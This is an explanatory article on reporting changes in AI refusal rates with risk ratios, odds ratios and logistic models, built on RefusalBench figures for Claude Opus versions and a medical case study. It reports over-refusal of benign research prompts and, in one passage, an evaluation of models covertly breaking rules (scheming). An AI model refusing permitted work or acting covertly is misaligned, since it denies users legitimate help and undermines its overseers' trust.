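# Interpreting effects of model changes on refusal rates and other yes/no outcomes

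## Refusal rates, model changes and the logistic model

Companies that build large language models train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Evaluators inside and outside the companies test how often the models decline. In most of these tests, each response gets a yes/no label. The refusal rate is the share of sampled responses to a stated set of prompts that count as refusals. The harmful-completion rate is the share in which the model gives the harmful content, or does the harmful act, that the test is about. The same statistics apply to both rates, so an argument about one also applies to the other.

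When a new version of a model has a different refusal rate, analysts can report the change in percentage points, as a ratio of rates, as a ratio of odds, or as a coefficient from a logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes/no outcomes. The resulting numbers can differ greatly in size, and even which prompts changed most can depend on the measure used.

### From prompts to a rate

The evaluator sends each prompt on a fixed list to the model several times, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may refuse on one try and answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but even setting it to zero doesn't always make the output repeatable. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots rate pseudo-scientific statements, one model version at temperature 0 refused to score a statement on some runs and gave it a score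 near 17 on others. Another version refused on all fifteen runs through its chat interface but gave a score of 25 every time through the API, the interface that programmers use. An evaluator who collected one response per prompt through one interface would have missed both inconsistencies.

A human or automated judge then labels each response as a refusal or not, sometimes incorrectly. The refusal rate is the number of refusals divided by the number of responses. If a model refuses on three of five tries at one prompt, its refusal rate on that prompt is 60%. Pooling the responses to all the prompts gives the rate for the whole list. This rate depends on which prompts are on the list, so a figure like "this model refuses 30% of the time" means little unless the reader knows what the prompts were.

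Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, ran an evaluation of this sort in May 2026 and published the rates in enough detail to work with. They wanted to know which models would help with legitimate research in protein design, and they wrote 141 prompts in 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple set much the same design task and differ in the protein that the task concerns:

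- In the benign prompt it is a human protein with no biosecurity flag.
- In the borderline prompt it comes from an organism that requires a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3) or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen.
- In the dual-use prompt it is a toxin, or comes from an organism on the US government's list of select agents or in the highest containment class.

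In one triple, for example, the requests are for a molecule that binds to a human growth-factor receptor, then to a protein of the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a staphylococcal toxin.

Weidener and colleagues sent every prompt to 19 models five times each, at temperature 0.7 and with the same short system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the user's message). Six of the 13,395 calls timed out, leaving 13,389 responses. Three other language models, from companies with no model in the main test, judged nearly all of the responses by majority vote. Responses from one tested model that was added late had two judges.

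The prompts within each triple are matched well but not perfectly. In the triple that the paper prints, the benign and dual-use prompts name different structure-prediction programs, and the dual-use prompt also asks for tighter binding. So a small part of any difference between tiers could come from the wording rather than the protein. Comparing two model versions on the same prompt avoids this problem.

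### What changes and what should stay the same

The simplest model change is the release of a new numbered version. A developer may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, or researchers may compare a model before and after a single stage of safety training. The change can also be outside the model. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, distinguish safeguards inside a model from separate automated filters that keep text from reaching the user. If a developer adds a filter, users will see more refusals even though the model is the same.

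Some model changes are not announced. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that prompts models on a biweekly schedule to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and records refusals. Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, which agreed with what OpenAI had said about it. But in August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of Israel-related content rose substantially without a new version number. The researchers could detect this change by comparing refusals before and after that date because they kept sending the same text.

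Keeping the prompts fixed matters because refusals depend heavily on the prompt. *RAW* (2026), which studies whether users continue a conversation after a refusal, illustrates the problem. Refusals concentrate in risky prompts, and people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the response is. A simple comparison of refused users with answered users therefore attributes an effect of the prompt to the refusal. Comparisons of two model versions can go wrong in the same way. If an evaluator measures the old version on last year's user traffic and the new version on this year's, and this year's users make riskier requests, the refusal rate will rise even if the two versions behave identically.

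The rest of the set-up has to stay fixed too. In a side experiment on 36 of their prompts, Weidener and colleagues varied only the system prompt. Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the responses under three of the wordings they tried. Under a fourth, which told it to decline anything that could plausibly help with harmful biological agents, it refused 86.7%. A shift like that would swamp most differences between versions. (It is also a perfectly good thing to study in its own right, as long as nobody mistakes it for a change in the model.)

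Judges can change as well. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the paper, later added Claude Opus 4.8 to its *RefusalBench* leaderboard with a benign refusal rate of 57%, against 77% for Opus 4.7. By then the company had replaced two of the three original judges, which were no longer available. The comparison therefore involves a change of both model and judges, and the company attaches a warning to it. The drop may still be real, since twenty points is a lot for a change of judges to produce.

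The step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, two releases by the developer Anthropic, is cleaner. The same judges labelled both versions on the same 141 prompts under the same system prompt. The paper's final tables give the following strict refusal rates, where a strict refusal is a response that declines outright or deflects to some other task:

| Prompts | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 33.3% | 76.6% |
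| Borderline | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Overall | 75.0% | 90.9% |

Each tier has 47 prompts with five samples per prompt, so each tier's rate is based on about 235 responses. On the benign prompts, Opus 4.6 refused about 78 times and Opus 4.7 about 180 times (computed). The overall rate is effectively the plain average of the three tier rates because the tiers are the same size. The figures describe responses returned through Anthropic's API and don't distinguish refusals by the model from blocks by a filter in front of it.

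This comparison depends on testing both versions on the same prompts. If an evaluator had tested Opus 4.6 only on the borderline prompts and Opus 4.7 only on the benign ones, the refusal rates would have been 91.5% and 76.6%. The newer version would have looked more permissive, although it refused at least as often in every tier.

Using the same prompts for both models also let Weidener and colleagues compare individual cases. They counted a prompt as refused if most of its five responses were refusals. By that rule, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Testing each model on different prompts could not have shown this, even if the overall refusal rates were the same.

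### Probability, odds and log-odds

A refusal rate is an estimate of a probability, the chance p that the model refuses a prompt of the given kind. Statisticians often rewrite this probability as odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The word "odds" comes from gambling, as Ding notes in the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024). Odds of 3 mean three refusals for every response that isn't a refusal, or a refusal rate of 75%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the logit is the function that turns a probability into log-odds.

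| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.111 (1 to 9) | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 (1 to 1) | 0 |
| 90% | 9 (9 to 1) | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 (99 to 1) | 4.60 |

Probabilities range from 0 to 1, odds range from 0 upwards without limit, and log-odds have no limit in either direction. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and refusal rates of 10% and 90% are equally far from zero on opposite sides. Counting answers instead of refusals therefore flips the sign of the log-odds but leaves the distances between them unchanged.

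To go back from log-odds x to a probability, one computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

For log-odds of 2.20, e^(−2.20) is about 0.11, and 1 divided by 1.11 is 0.90.

When a probability is small, the odds are nearly equal to it (a probability of 0.01 gives odds of 0.0101), which is probably one reason people confuse the two. At the high rates common in refusal testing, they differ widely. Opus 4.7's benign refusal rate of 76.6% corresponds to odds of 3.27 and log-odds of 1.19 (computed). Opus 4.6's rate of 33.3% corresponds to odds of 0.50 and log-odds of −0.69.

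The odds of a 100% rate are undefined because the formula would divide by zero, and the log-odds of 0% and 100% are minus and plus infinity. This is a nuisance with RefusalBench, where both Opus versions refused in every dual-use response.

### The logistic model

The logistic model is an equation for the log-odds. For a comparison of two versions on two kinds of prompt it reads

logit(p) = b0 + b1·change + b2·prompt type

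Here p is the probability of a refusal. "Change" is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one, and "prompt type" is, say, 0 for a benign prompt and 1 for a borderline one. The analyst estimates the coefficients b0, b1 and b2 from the labelled responses.

When both inputs are 0, only b0 remains, so b0 is the log-odds that the old version refuses a benign prompt. The coefficient b2 is the difference in log-odds between a borderline and a benign prompt for the same version. Evaluators usually care about b1, which is the change in the log-odds of refusal when the new version replaces the old one and the kind of prompt stays the same. Ding calls such a coefficient the conditional log odds ratio, "conditional" because the other inputs are held fixed. The exponential of b1 is an odds ratio, the odds of refusal under the new version divided by the odds under the old one. b1 is not a change in percentage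 points, and a b1 of 0.5 does not mean that refusals rose by half.

With one kind of prompt, the logistic model only rewrites two rates, so a regression is unnecessary. On the benign prompts alone, b0 is −0.69, the log-odds for Opus 4.6, and b1 is 1.19 minus −0.69, or 1.88 (computed).

With two kinds of prompt the model begins to do some work, because one b1 now has to serve for both. Statistical software finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means that it searches for the values under which the observed labels would have been most probable. With the benign and borderline rates above and 235 responses behind each, the result is b0 = −0.62, b1 = 1.71 and b2 = 2.78 (computed). The predicted log-odds for Opus 4.7 on a borderline prompt are then

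−0.62 + 1.71 + 2.78 = 3.87

and 1 / (1 + e^(−3.87)) is 98.0%. The other three predictions come out the same way:

| Version and prompts | Observed rate | Logistic model (computed) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, benign | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Opus 4.7, benign | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.6, borderline | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| Opus 4.7, borderline | 96.2% | 98.0% |

Each prediction is off by a little under two points. The errors cancel because, as Ding shows, the average prediction in a logistic model with an intercept (the term b0) always equals the average outcome. The predictions are not exact because the equation applies the same shift in log-odds to both kinds of prompt, and the actual shift between versions was different for each. The calculation excludes the dual-use prompts because their log-odds are infinite. Weidener and colleagues had the same problem in their own regression and refitted it on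 the benign and borderline tiers.

The logistic model always predicts a probability between 0 and 1, because the formula that turns log-odds back into a probability can't give a value outside that range. The linear probability model instead writes the probability itself as a sum, p = a0 + a1·change + a2·prompt type. This makes a1 a plain difference in percentage points, but the sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1. An ordinary least-squares fit of this model to the same four Opus rates predicts that Opus 4.7 refuses 106% of borderline prompts (computed).

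The linear model's impossible predictions matter more for some uses than for others. In an example that Ding simulated, the linear and logistic models sorted 100 cases into likely and unlikely in the same way, and he regards the impossible predictions as a minor problem when sorting is the only goal. But evaluators of refusals want the rates themselves, and those are often close to 0% or 100%, where a linear model does worst. Nine of the 19 models in RefusalBench refused less than 5% of the time overall, and both Opus versions had refusal rates at or near 100% on dual-use prompts.

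More often, analysts use a logistic model because they want to handle several factors at once. Weidener and colleagues modelled refusal on whether the model came from Anthropic, the kind of design task and the risk tier, so that they could compare providers with task and tier held constant. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) uses logistic regression to relate refusals by Claude and ChatGPT to the relationship and the behaviour that a prompt describes. A table of raw rates for every combination of features soon has dozens of cells with few responses in each, and a regression condenses it to one coefficient per feature. However, the regression assumes that each feature shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the others are, which is the assumption that made the Opus predictions miss by two points. Analysts can relax it by adding terms that let the shift vary.

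The equation can also handle repeated sampling. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) models yes/no outcomes such as accuracy and whether a response cites a source, and gives each prompt its own starting log-odds instead of a common b0. The analysis can then include both prompts that nearly always fail and prompts that nearly always succeed, without assuming that repeated responses to the same prompt are independent.

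A paper can use a logistic model without reporting its coefficients. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) uses one for its yes/no outcomes and states the main effects as differences in probability. Many other papers report odds ratios and leave the conversion to the reader. Ding remarks that many practitioners find logistic coefficients difficult to interpret, and the Opus data illustrate the difficulty. A b1 of 1.71 is a defensible summary of the change on the benign and borderline prompts, but a biologist can't read from it how many more of her requests will fail. The raw rates don't give a single figure for the rise in refusals between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 either, because they went from a third to three quarters in one tier, rose slightly in another, and had no room to move in the last.

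## Percentage points, risk ratios and odds ratios

On the benign prompts in RefusalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the time and Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. An analyst can subtract one rate from the other, divide one by the other, or convert both to odds and then divide. With p0 for the baseline rate and p1 for the rate after the change, the three results are:

- The percentage-point difference, p1 − p0. Medical researchers call it the risk difference.
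- The risk ratio, p1 / p0.
- The odds ratio, [p1 / (1 − p1)] / [p0 / (1 − p0)].

"Risk" here just means probability, so a risk ratio for refusals doesn't imply that refusing is bad. If the rate doesn't change, the difference is 0 and both ratios are 1.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the published rates give the following figures (all computed):

| Prompts | Refusal rates | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
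|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 33.3% → 76.6% | +43.3 points | 2.30 | 6.6 |
| Borderline | 91.5% → 96.2% | +4.7 points | 1.05 | 2.4 |
| All three tiers | 75.0% → 90.9% | +15.9 points | 1.21 | 3.3 |

On the dual-use prompts, both versions always refused, so the difference is 0, the risk ratio is 1 and the odds ratio is undefined.

The percentage-point difference is the number of extra refusals per 100 requests, about 43 for benign requests. The risk ratio is the factor by which the refusal rate grew. The odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of refusal, the ratio of refusals to other responses, grew. On benign requests, the odds went from one refusal for every two other responses to a little over three refusals for every one. The odds ratio is also the exponential of the logistic coefficient, here e^1.88.

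Opus 4.7 refuses about five more borderline requests in every hundred than its predecessor, but a reader who saw only the odds ratio of 2.4 might think it refuses them more than twice as often.

### Percent and percentage points

The benign refusal rate rose by 43.3 percentage points from a baseline of 33.3%, a relative increase of 130% (43.3 / 33.3). A careful reader who saw "benign refusals rose by 43%" would multiply 33.3% by 1.43 and get 47.6%, far below the true rate. The same mistake would matter little for the borderline prompts, because their baseline is near 100% and the two figures are therefore nearly equal (4.7 points and 5%).

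Multiples cause a similar problem. "2.3 times as high" is clear, but "2.3 times higher" could mean an increase of 230%, which would make the new rate 3.3 times the old one. Most writers intend the same thing by both phrases. Weidener and colleagues remove the doubt by giving everything at once: they describe a 2.33-fold increase in benign refusals, from 32.9% to 76.6%, and add that this is 43.7 percentage points. (Their figures differ slightly from those in the table because they start from Opus 4.5, which refused almost exactly as often as Opus 4.6.)

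### Counting refusals or counting the rest

A user who needs help cares more about the responses that aren't refusals. On the borderline prompts, these fell from 8.5% to 3.8%, or from about 20 of 235 responses to about 9 (computed). In relative terms, the same model change raised refusals by 5% and cut non-refusals by 55%.

The percentage-point difference is 4.7 for both refusals and non-refusals, but with opposite signs. The odds ratio is 2.35 for refusals and its reciprocal, 0.43, for non-refusals. The risk ratio is 1.05 for refusals and 0.45 for non-refusals, and calculating one from the other requires the baseline rate.

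A writer can truthfully make the same change sound trivial ("refusals rose by 5%") or drastic ("the model now helps less than half as often"). The choice of description matters even more for harmful requests. If a safeguard raises refusals from 98% to 99% and all the remaining responses are harmful, the refusal rate has risen by about 1% while the harmful-completion rate has halved. The halving is usually the more useful description because the safeguard exists to prevent harmful completions.

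A formula connects the two risk ratios to the odds ratio. Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006), in *Authors' Reply*, a response to a reader of a medical journal, write it in a form that amounts to

odds ratio = (risk ratio for the outcome) / (risk ratio for its absence)

For the benign prompts, this is 2.30 divided by 0.35, or about 6.6. The odds ratio is further from 1 than either risk ratio because it combines the increase in refusals with the decrease in all other responses.

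RefusalBench scores each model with Youden's J, which it defines as the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. It reports that J fell by 65% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, from 0.671 to 0.234. Both versions refused in every dual-use response, so for these models J is just 100% minus the benign refusal rate. The 65% fall in J, the 2.33-fold rise in the benign refusal rate and the 43.7-point rise in that rate are therefore three descriptions of the same change.

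### An odds ratio read as a risk ratio

The most common mistake is to read an odds ratio as a risk ratio. Weidener and colleagues do this when they compare types of design task. They fitted a logistic regression only to the responses of Anthropic's four models to benign prompts. The reference was structure prediction, the task these models refused least. The odds ratio for enzyme design was 45.53, which they describe as "45.5× more likely to be refused than structure prediction".

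The models refused in 83.6% of the enzyme-design responses and 10.1% of the structure-prediction responses, which is 8.3 times as often (computed). They can't have refused 45.5 times as often, because 45.5 times 10.1% is about 460%.

The odds ratio is correct, and only the sentence describing it is wrong. The published rates fit 10 refusals in 99 responses for structure prediction and 133 in 159 for enzyme design. The odds of refusal are then 10 to 89 and 133 to 26, and dividing the second odds by the first gives 45.5 (computed).

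The other tasks in the same regression show how the two ratios drift apart. The rates and odds ratios below are the paper's, and the other columns are computed:

| Task | Refusal rate | Points above structure prediction | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | 10.1% | – | 1 | 1 |
| Protocol design | 25.0% | 14.9 | 2.5 | 2.97 |
| Bioinformatics scripting | 27.0% | 16.9 | 2.7 | 3.29 |
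| Binder design | 33.9% | 23.8 | 3.4 | 4.56 |
| De novo protein design | 39.2% | 29.1 | 3.9 | 5.73 |
| Sequence design | 48.3% | 38.2 | 4.8 | 8.33 |
| Enzyme design | 83.6% | 73.5 | 8.3 | 45.53 |
| Stability optimisation | 100% | 89.9 | 9.9 | none |

Confusing the odds ratio with the risk ratio would produce an error of about a fifth for protocol design and more than fivefold for enzyme design. With a baseline of 10.1%, the risk ratio cannot exceed 9.9, its value for stability optimisation, while the odds ratio grows without limit as the refusal rate nears 100%. Multiplying X by the baseline rate is therefore a quick check on any claim that an outcome is "X times as likely". If the result is over 100%, X is not a risk ratio.

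The paper's abstract gives another large odds ratio, correctly labeled, of 21.03 for Anthropic's models compared with all the others, holding task and tier constant. Readers could still misread this as meaning that Anthropic's models were 21 times as likely to refuse. Averaged over the three tiers, Anthropic's models refused about 79% of the time and the others about 18%, a risk ratio of 4.3 (computed).

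### The cardiac-referral study

The same confusion affected American press coverage of a medical study in 1999. Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, showed each of 720 primary-care physicians a recorded interview with a patient who had chest pain. The patients were played by Black and white actors of both sexes, who wore identical gowns and read from the same scripts. Each physician then decided whether to refer the patient for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries.

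The physicians referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women. They also referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the Black patients. A table in the article lists all four rates, but the abstract gives only odds ratios: 0.60 for women compared with men, 0.60 for Black patients compared with white patients, and 0.4 for Black women compared with white men.

Much of the press reported that Black people and women were "40% less likely" to get a referral. A trade article, *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), went further and said that Black women received just 40% of the referrals of white men. Some reporters did find the underlying rates. A contemporary press digest, California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, quotes the Philadelphia Inquirer giving 91% for white men and 85% for Black patients and women. (The 91% is right for white men, though the table gives it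 for all men and for all white patients.)

Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth published a correction in the same journal that July. As Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care* recounts, they pointed out that physicians had referred Black patients only 7% less often than white patients, since 84.7 divided by 90.6 is 0.93. They also split the results by both race and sex. Physicians had referred white men, Black men and white women at the same rate, 90.6%, and Black women at 78.8%. The average of 90.6 and 78.8 is 84.7, so the lower rate for Black women accounted for both the apparent race and sex gaps. Much of the shortfall came from a single actress, the older of the two Black women.

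| Comparison | Referral rates | Difference | Risk ratio (computed) | Published odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white patients | 84.7% and 90.6% | −5.9 points | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| Black women and white men | 78.8% and 90.6% | −11.8 points | 0.87 | 0.4 |

The journal's editors accepted the criticism and wrote, "We should not have allowed the use of odds ratios in the abstract." According to California Healthline, Schulman and his co-authors conceded that the odds ratios had probably caused confusion, and B. Wine Kong, president of the Association of Black Cardiologists, responded that there was a difference in care no matter how anyone reported it.

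The arithmetic partly supports Kong. The Dartmouth researchers' "7% less often" also depends on counting the patients who were referred rather than those who weren't. The physicians did not refer 9.4% of white men and 21.2% of Black women, so Black women were 2.3 times as likely to go without a referral (computed). That ratio would be more informative if every patient needed the test. The Dartmouth researchers doubted that every patient did, because they thought an overall referral rate of almost 90% was implausibly high for a test that carries real risks. Which risk ratio to put first therefore depended on a medical judgement about the test, but "40% less likely" was wrong either way.

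Errors on this scale seem to be uncommon in the leading medical journals. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) examined randomised trials that five major journals published in 2008. Of 193 trials with a yes/no primary outcome, 24 reported an odds ratio for it, and in five of those the odds ratio differed from the risk ratio by more than 100%.

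### When the two ratios nearly agree

If an outcome is rare in both groups, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. This is because the odds ratio equals the risk ratio divided by the risk ratio for the outcome's absence, which is then close to 1. Rosendaal and Reitsma give the example of a disease that affects 1% of people without some trait and 2.5% of people with it. The risk ratio is 2.5 and the odds ratio is 2.54 (computed).

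The agreement fades as the rates rise. In each row below the rate doubles, so the risk ratio is always 2 (all figures computed):

| Before | After | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.02 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.11 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.67 |
| 40% | 80% | 6.00 |
| 49% | 98% | 51.0 |

Knol and colleagues warn that an odds ratio can substantially overestimate the risk ratio when the outcome occurs in more than 10% of cases. Both rates have to be low for the two ratios to be close, so checking only the baseline against this threshold isn't enough. In RefusalBench, the baseline refusal rate, for structure prediction, is almost exactly 10%, but the models refused enzyme design so often that its odds ratio is more than five times its risk ratio.

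Medical papers also contain misleading odds ratios for more ordinary changes. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a trial in which 73.8% of people with a fever got a malaria test when a subsidy was available, against 51% without the subsidy. The risk ratio is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7. In another of its examples, the baseline rate of antibiotic use was 78%, and point-of-care testing had a risk ratio of 0.82, which is a fall of 18%. The odds ratio was 0.50, which someone could easily read as half as many patients on antibiotics.

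Refusal tests cover the whole range of rates, from low to high. When a model rarely refuses, or rarely produces harmful content, both before and after a change, readers can safely treat the odds ratio for that outcome as a risk ratio. The two ratios differ too much for this at refusal rates like those of the two Opus versions.

The odds ratio does have one practical advantage, which is that it can be estimated from data that keep more of one outcome than the other. Rosendaal and Reitsma defend its use in case-control studies, where researchers recruit people with and without a disease separately and so can't measure how common the disease is. Stored conversations can create the same problem for an evaluator. Suppose a developer kept every refusal from the benign Opus test but only one in ten of the other responses. The archive would hold about 78 refusals and 16 other responses from Opus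 4.6, and 180 refusals and 5 or 6 others from Opus 4.7. The risk ratio in the archive would be about 1.17 instead of 2.30. The odds ratio would still be about 6.6, because discarding nine tenths of the other responses multiplies the odds of refusal by ten for both versions, and the two factors cancel (computed). The odds ratio is only preserved if the developer discards the other responses at the same rate for both versions.

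### Large reductions from low baselines

When the baseline rate is low, a large relative change can involve few cases. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training designed to stop models from scheming, or pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. In OpenAI's model o3, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from about 13% to 0.4%.

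The share of test runs with a covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, a drop of 12.6 percentage points, or 97% (computed). The risk ratio is 0.031, and the odds ratio is close to it at 0.027. The share of runs without a covert action rose from 87% to 99.6%, a risk ratio of only 1.14.

The thirtyfold reduction is a fair description of the test results, but how many covert actions the training would prevent in ordinary work also depends on how often the untrained model would act covertly there. In a million runs like those in the tests, the training would prevent about 126,000 covert actions. If the untrained model acted covertly in one ordinary task out of 10,000 and the same ratio held, the training would prevent about 97 per million tasks. The ratio may not hold in ordinary work, however.

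Ratios are also unstable when one of the rates is very small. In RefusalBench, Zhipu's GLM-5 refused 0.4% of benign responses and 8.9% of dual-use ones, while xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% and 81.7%. The risk ratios between the tiers are similar, about 21 for GLM-5 and 27 for Grok 4.20, but the differences are 8.5 and 78.7 percentage points (computed). GLM-5's 0.4% is also a single refusal in 235 responses. With one more benign refusal, its ratio would have dropped from 21 to between 10 and 11, while the difference would barely have changed. Similarly, if o3's rate after training had been 0.8% instead of 0.4%, the thirtyfold reduction would have become sixteenfold, while the 12.6-point fall would have become 12.2 points.

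### What developers and journals report

Weidener and colleagues say that safety evaluations, including those developers publish about their own models, have mainly used overall or domain-average refusal rates. They add that developers now compete openly on over-refusal and claim lower false-refusal rates with each generation.

If the prompts are the same, a pair of plain rates is a good way to report a change. A reader can calculate the percentage-point difference, risk ratio and odds ratio from the two rates, but can't recover the rates from any one of these measures. Averaging across tiers causes more trouble. The overall refusal rate rose by 15.9 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but none of the three tiers rose by that amount. Benign refusals rose by almost three times as much, borderline refusals by less than a third as much, and dual-use refusals not at all. Weidener and colleagues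 want model documentation to report how well a model separates legitimate requests from dangerous ones, alongside the refusal rate. Readers could work this out from the rates for each tier.

CONSORT, the main guideline for reports of randomised trials in medicine, recommends reporting both an absolute and a relative effect size for a yes/no outcome. The absolute figure stops a large ratio from hiding a small change, and the relative figure shows when a small change has removed most of a rare harm. According to Dartmouth Medicine, after the cardiac-referral episode Welch saw direct evidence that the New England Journal of Medicine was checking papers for odds ratios that readers might mistake for risk ratios.

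An evaluator could follow the CONSORT recommendation in one sentence, such as "On 47 benign prompts with five samples each, the refusal rate rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, an increase of 43.3 percentage points and a risk ratio of 2.30." The evaluator can add an odds ratio from a regression to the same sentence, and the rates next to it will keep most readers from misinterpreting it.

### Which measure carries over to a new baseline

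Evaluators often want to use a result from one set of prompts to predict the result on another. This requires a measure that stays roughly constant when the baseline rate changes, a property medical statisticians call portability. The statisticians disagree about which measure has it.

The percentage-point difference in one group is a weak guide to the difference in a group with another baseline rate. Clinicians sometimes restate the difference as the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the difference and gives the number of patients a doctor must treat to change one outcome. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) quotes conflicting statements on the subject, including a warning from Cook and Sackett (1995) that this number is hard to apply to a patient whose baseline risk differs from that of the trial's patients. The Opus change produced one extra refusal for every 2.3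 benign requests and one for every 21 borderline requests (computed), so neither number could have been used to predict the other.

Clinical researchers have generally considered the risk ratio more portable across populations than the odds ratio. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, which set off a published debate. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper about combining trial results, summarises their argument. A rate can't exceed 100%, so a single risk ratio can't hold across populations with widely varying baselines, whereas a single odds ratio can. For example, a rate of 60% can't double, but doubling the odds always gives a valid probability.

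This argument shows only that a constant odds ratio is possible at every baseline, so real odds ratios may still vary. Xiao, Chen and colleagues replied in the same debate that there may be no portable measure. They recommended reporting the effect separately for different baseline risks, using a statistical model that estimates the baseline and the effect together and allows them to be correlated. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* also quotes advice to assume a roughly constant risk ratio unless there is evidence against it, and a passage questioning the evidence for the common belief that risk ratios vary less than risk differences.

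The Opus data allow a small test. Each row below takes one measure of the change on benign prompts, assumes that it also holds on borderline prompts, and predicts Opus 4.7's borderline refusal rate from Opus 4.6's rate of 91.5% (all computed):

| Measure assumed constant | Predicted borderline refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Difference, +43.3 points | 134.8% |
| Risk ratio for refusals, 2.30 | 210% |
| Odds ratio, 6.6 | 98.6% |
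| Risk ratio for non-refusals, 0.35 | 97.0% |
| Observed | 96.2% |

The first two predictions are impossible, as Doi and colleagues' argument implies. But the risk ratio for non-refusals gave a closer prediction than the odds ratio. It also can't produce an impossible rate here, because multiplying a probability by a ratio below 1 always gives a probability. The objection that risk ratios can predict rates above 100% therefore applies only to the outcome that becomes more common, and an analyst can avoid it by counting the outcome that becomes rarer.

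This single comparison rests on very few responses. Out of 235 responses, the odds ratio predicts about 3 non-refusals, the non-refusal risk ratio predicts 7, and Opus 4.7 gave 9. The paper's breakdown by task suggests that the borderline non-refusals came from only the five prompts about writing bioinformatics scripts. With a different set of prompts, the odds ratio could easily have given the better prediction.

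*Hidden in Plain Sight* accepts the portability argument for odds ratios but still calls a switch to risk ratios reasonable, because pooling groups that all have the same odds ratio can produce a different one. The choice matters much less for prompts already tested on both versions of a model, because an evaluator can report the two refusal rates for each kind of prompt without assuming that any measure is constant. The evaluator needs that assumption only to predict refusals on untested prompts, and the safest way to check it is to run a sample of those prompts through both versions.

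## Why one coefficient gives different changes in probability

The logistic model of the benign and borderline Opus rates has a single coefficient for the change of version, 1.71. The change raises the predicted refusal rate by about 40 percentage points on the benign prompts but only about 8 on the borderline ones. The coefficient is a fixed shift in log-odds, and the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability.

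### From a coefficient to a change in probability

A graph of probability against log-odds is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Differentiating p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) gives its slope:

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

The last step works because 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is p and e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)) is 1 − p. If an input has the coefficient b, each unit of it adds b to the log-odds, so the slope of the probability against that input is

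marginal effect = b · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The marginal effect is therefore largest at 50%, where it equals b/4.

This formula suits a continuous input, such as the length of a prompt or a person's age. In *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, Norton and Dowd (2018) used American health data to model whether 16,278 adults under 65 took any prescription drug, given their age, sex and insurance. The coefficient for age is 0.0388, which is an odds ratio of 1.04 per year for everybody. But one more year raises an uninsured man's predicted probability by 0.51 points at age 20 and by 0.97 points at age 60. For an insured woman, the increase shrinks with age, from 0.93 points at 20 to 0.42 at 60 (computed from their coefficients). The curve is steepest at 50%, and the man's probability rises towards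 that point from about 16% at age 20, while the woman's starts at about 60% and moves further from it.

Replacing an old model version with a new one is a yes/no input, and there's no such thing as a tiny step between the two. The analyst should compute both predicted probabilities and subtract:

change = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x0 + b))) − 1 / (1 + e^(−x0))

Here x0 is the log-odds before the change, with the contributions of all the other inputs included. That is how the kind of prompt can alter the effect of a new version in percentage points even when the model has no term for it. A reader with only a baseline rate p0 and an odds ratio OR can get the new rate from an equivalent formula:

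p1 = OR · p0 / (1 − p0 + OR · p0)

Norton and Dowd call the difference for a yes/no input an incremental effect and keep "marginal effect" for the slope. Other researchers use "marginal effect" for both. For example, *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory* models whether players answer correctly about a figure from their own country or another one. It reports marginal effects because log-odds are hard to interpret. The marginal effect is the difference in predicted probability for a yes/no input and the slope for a continuous one.

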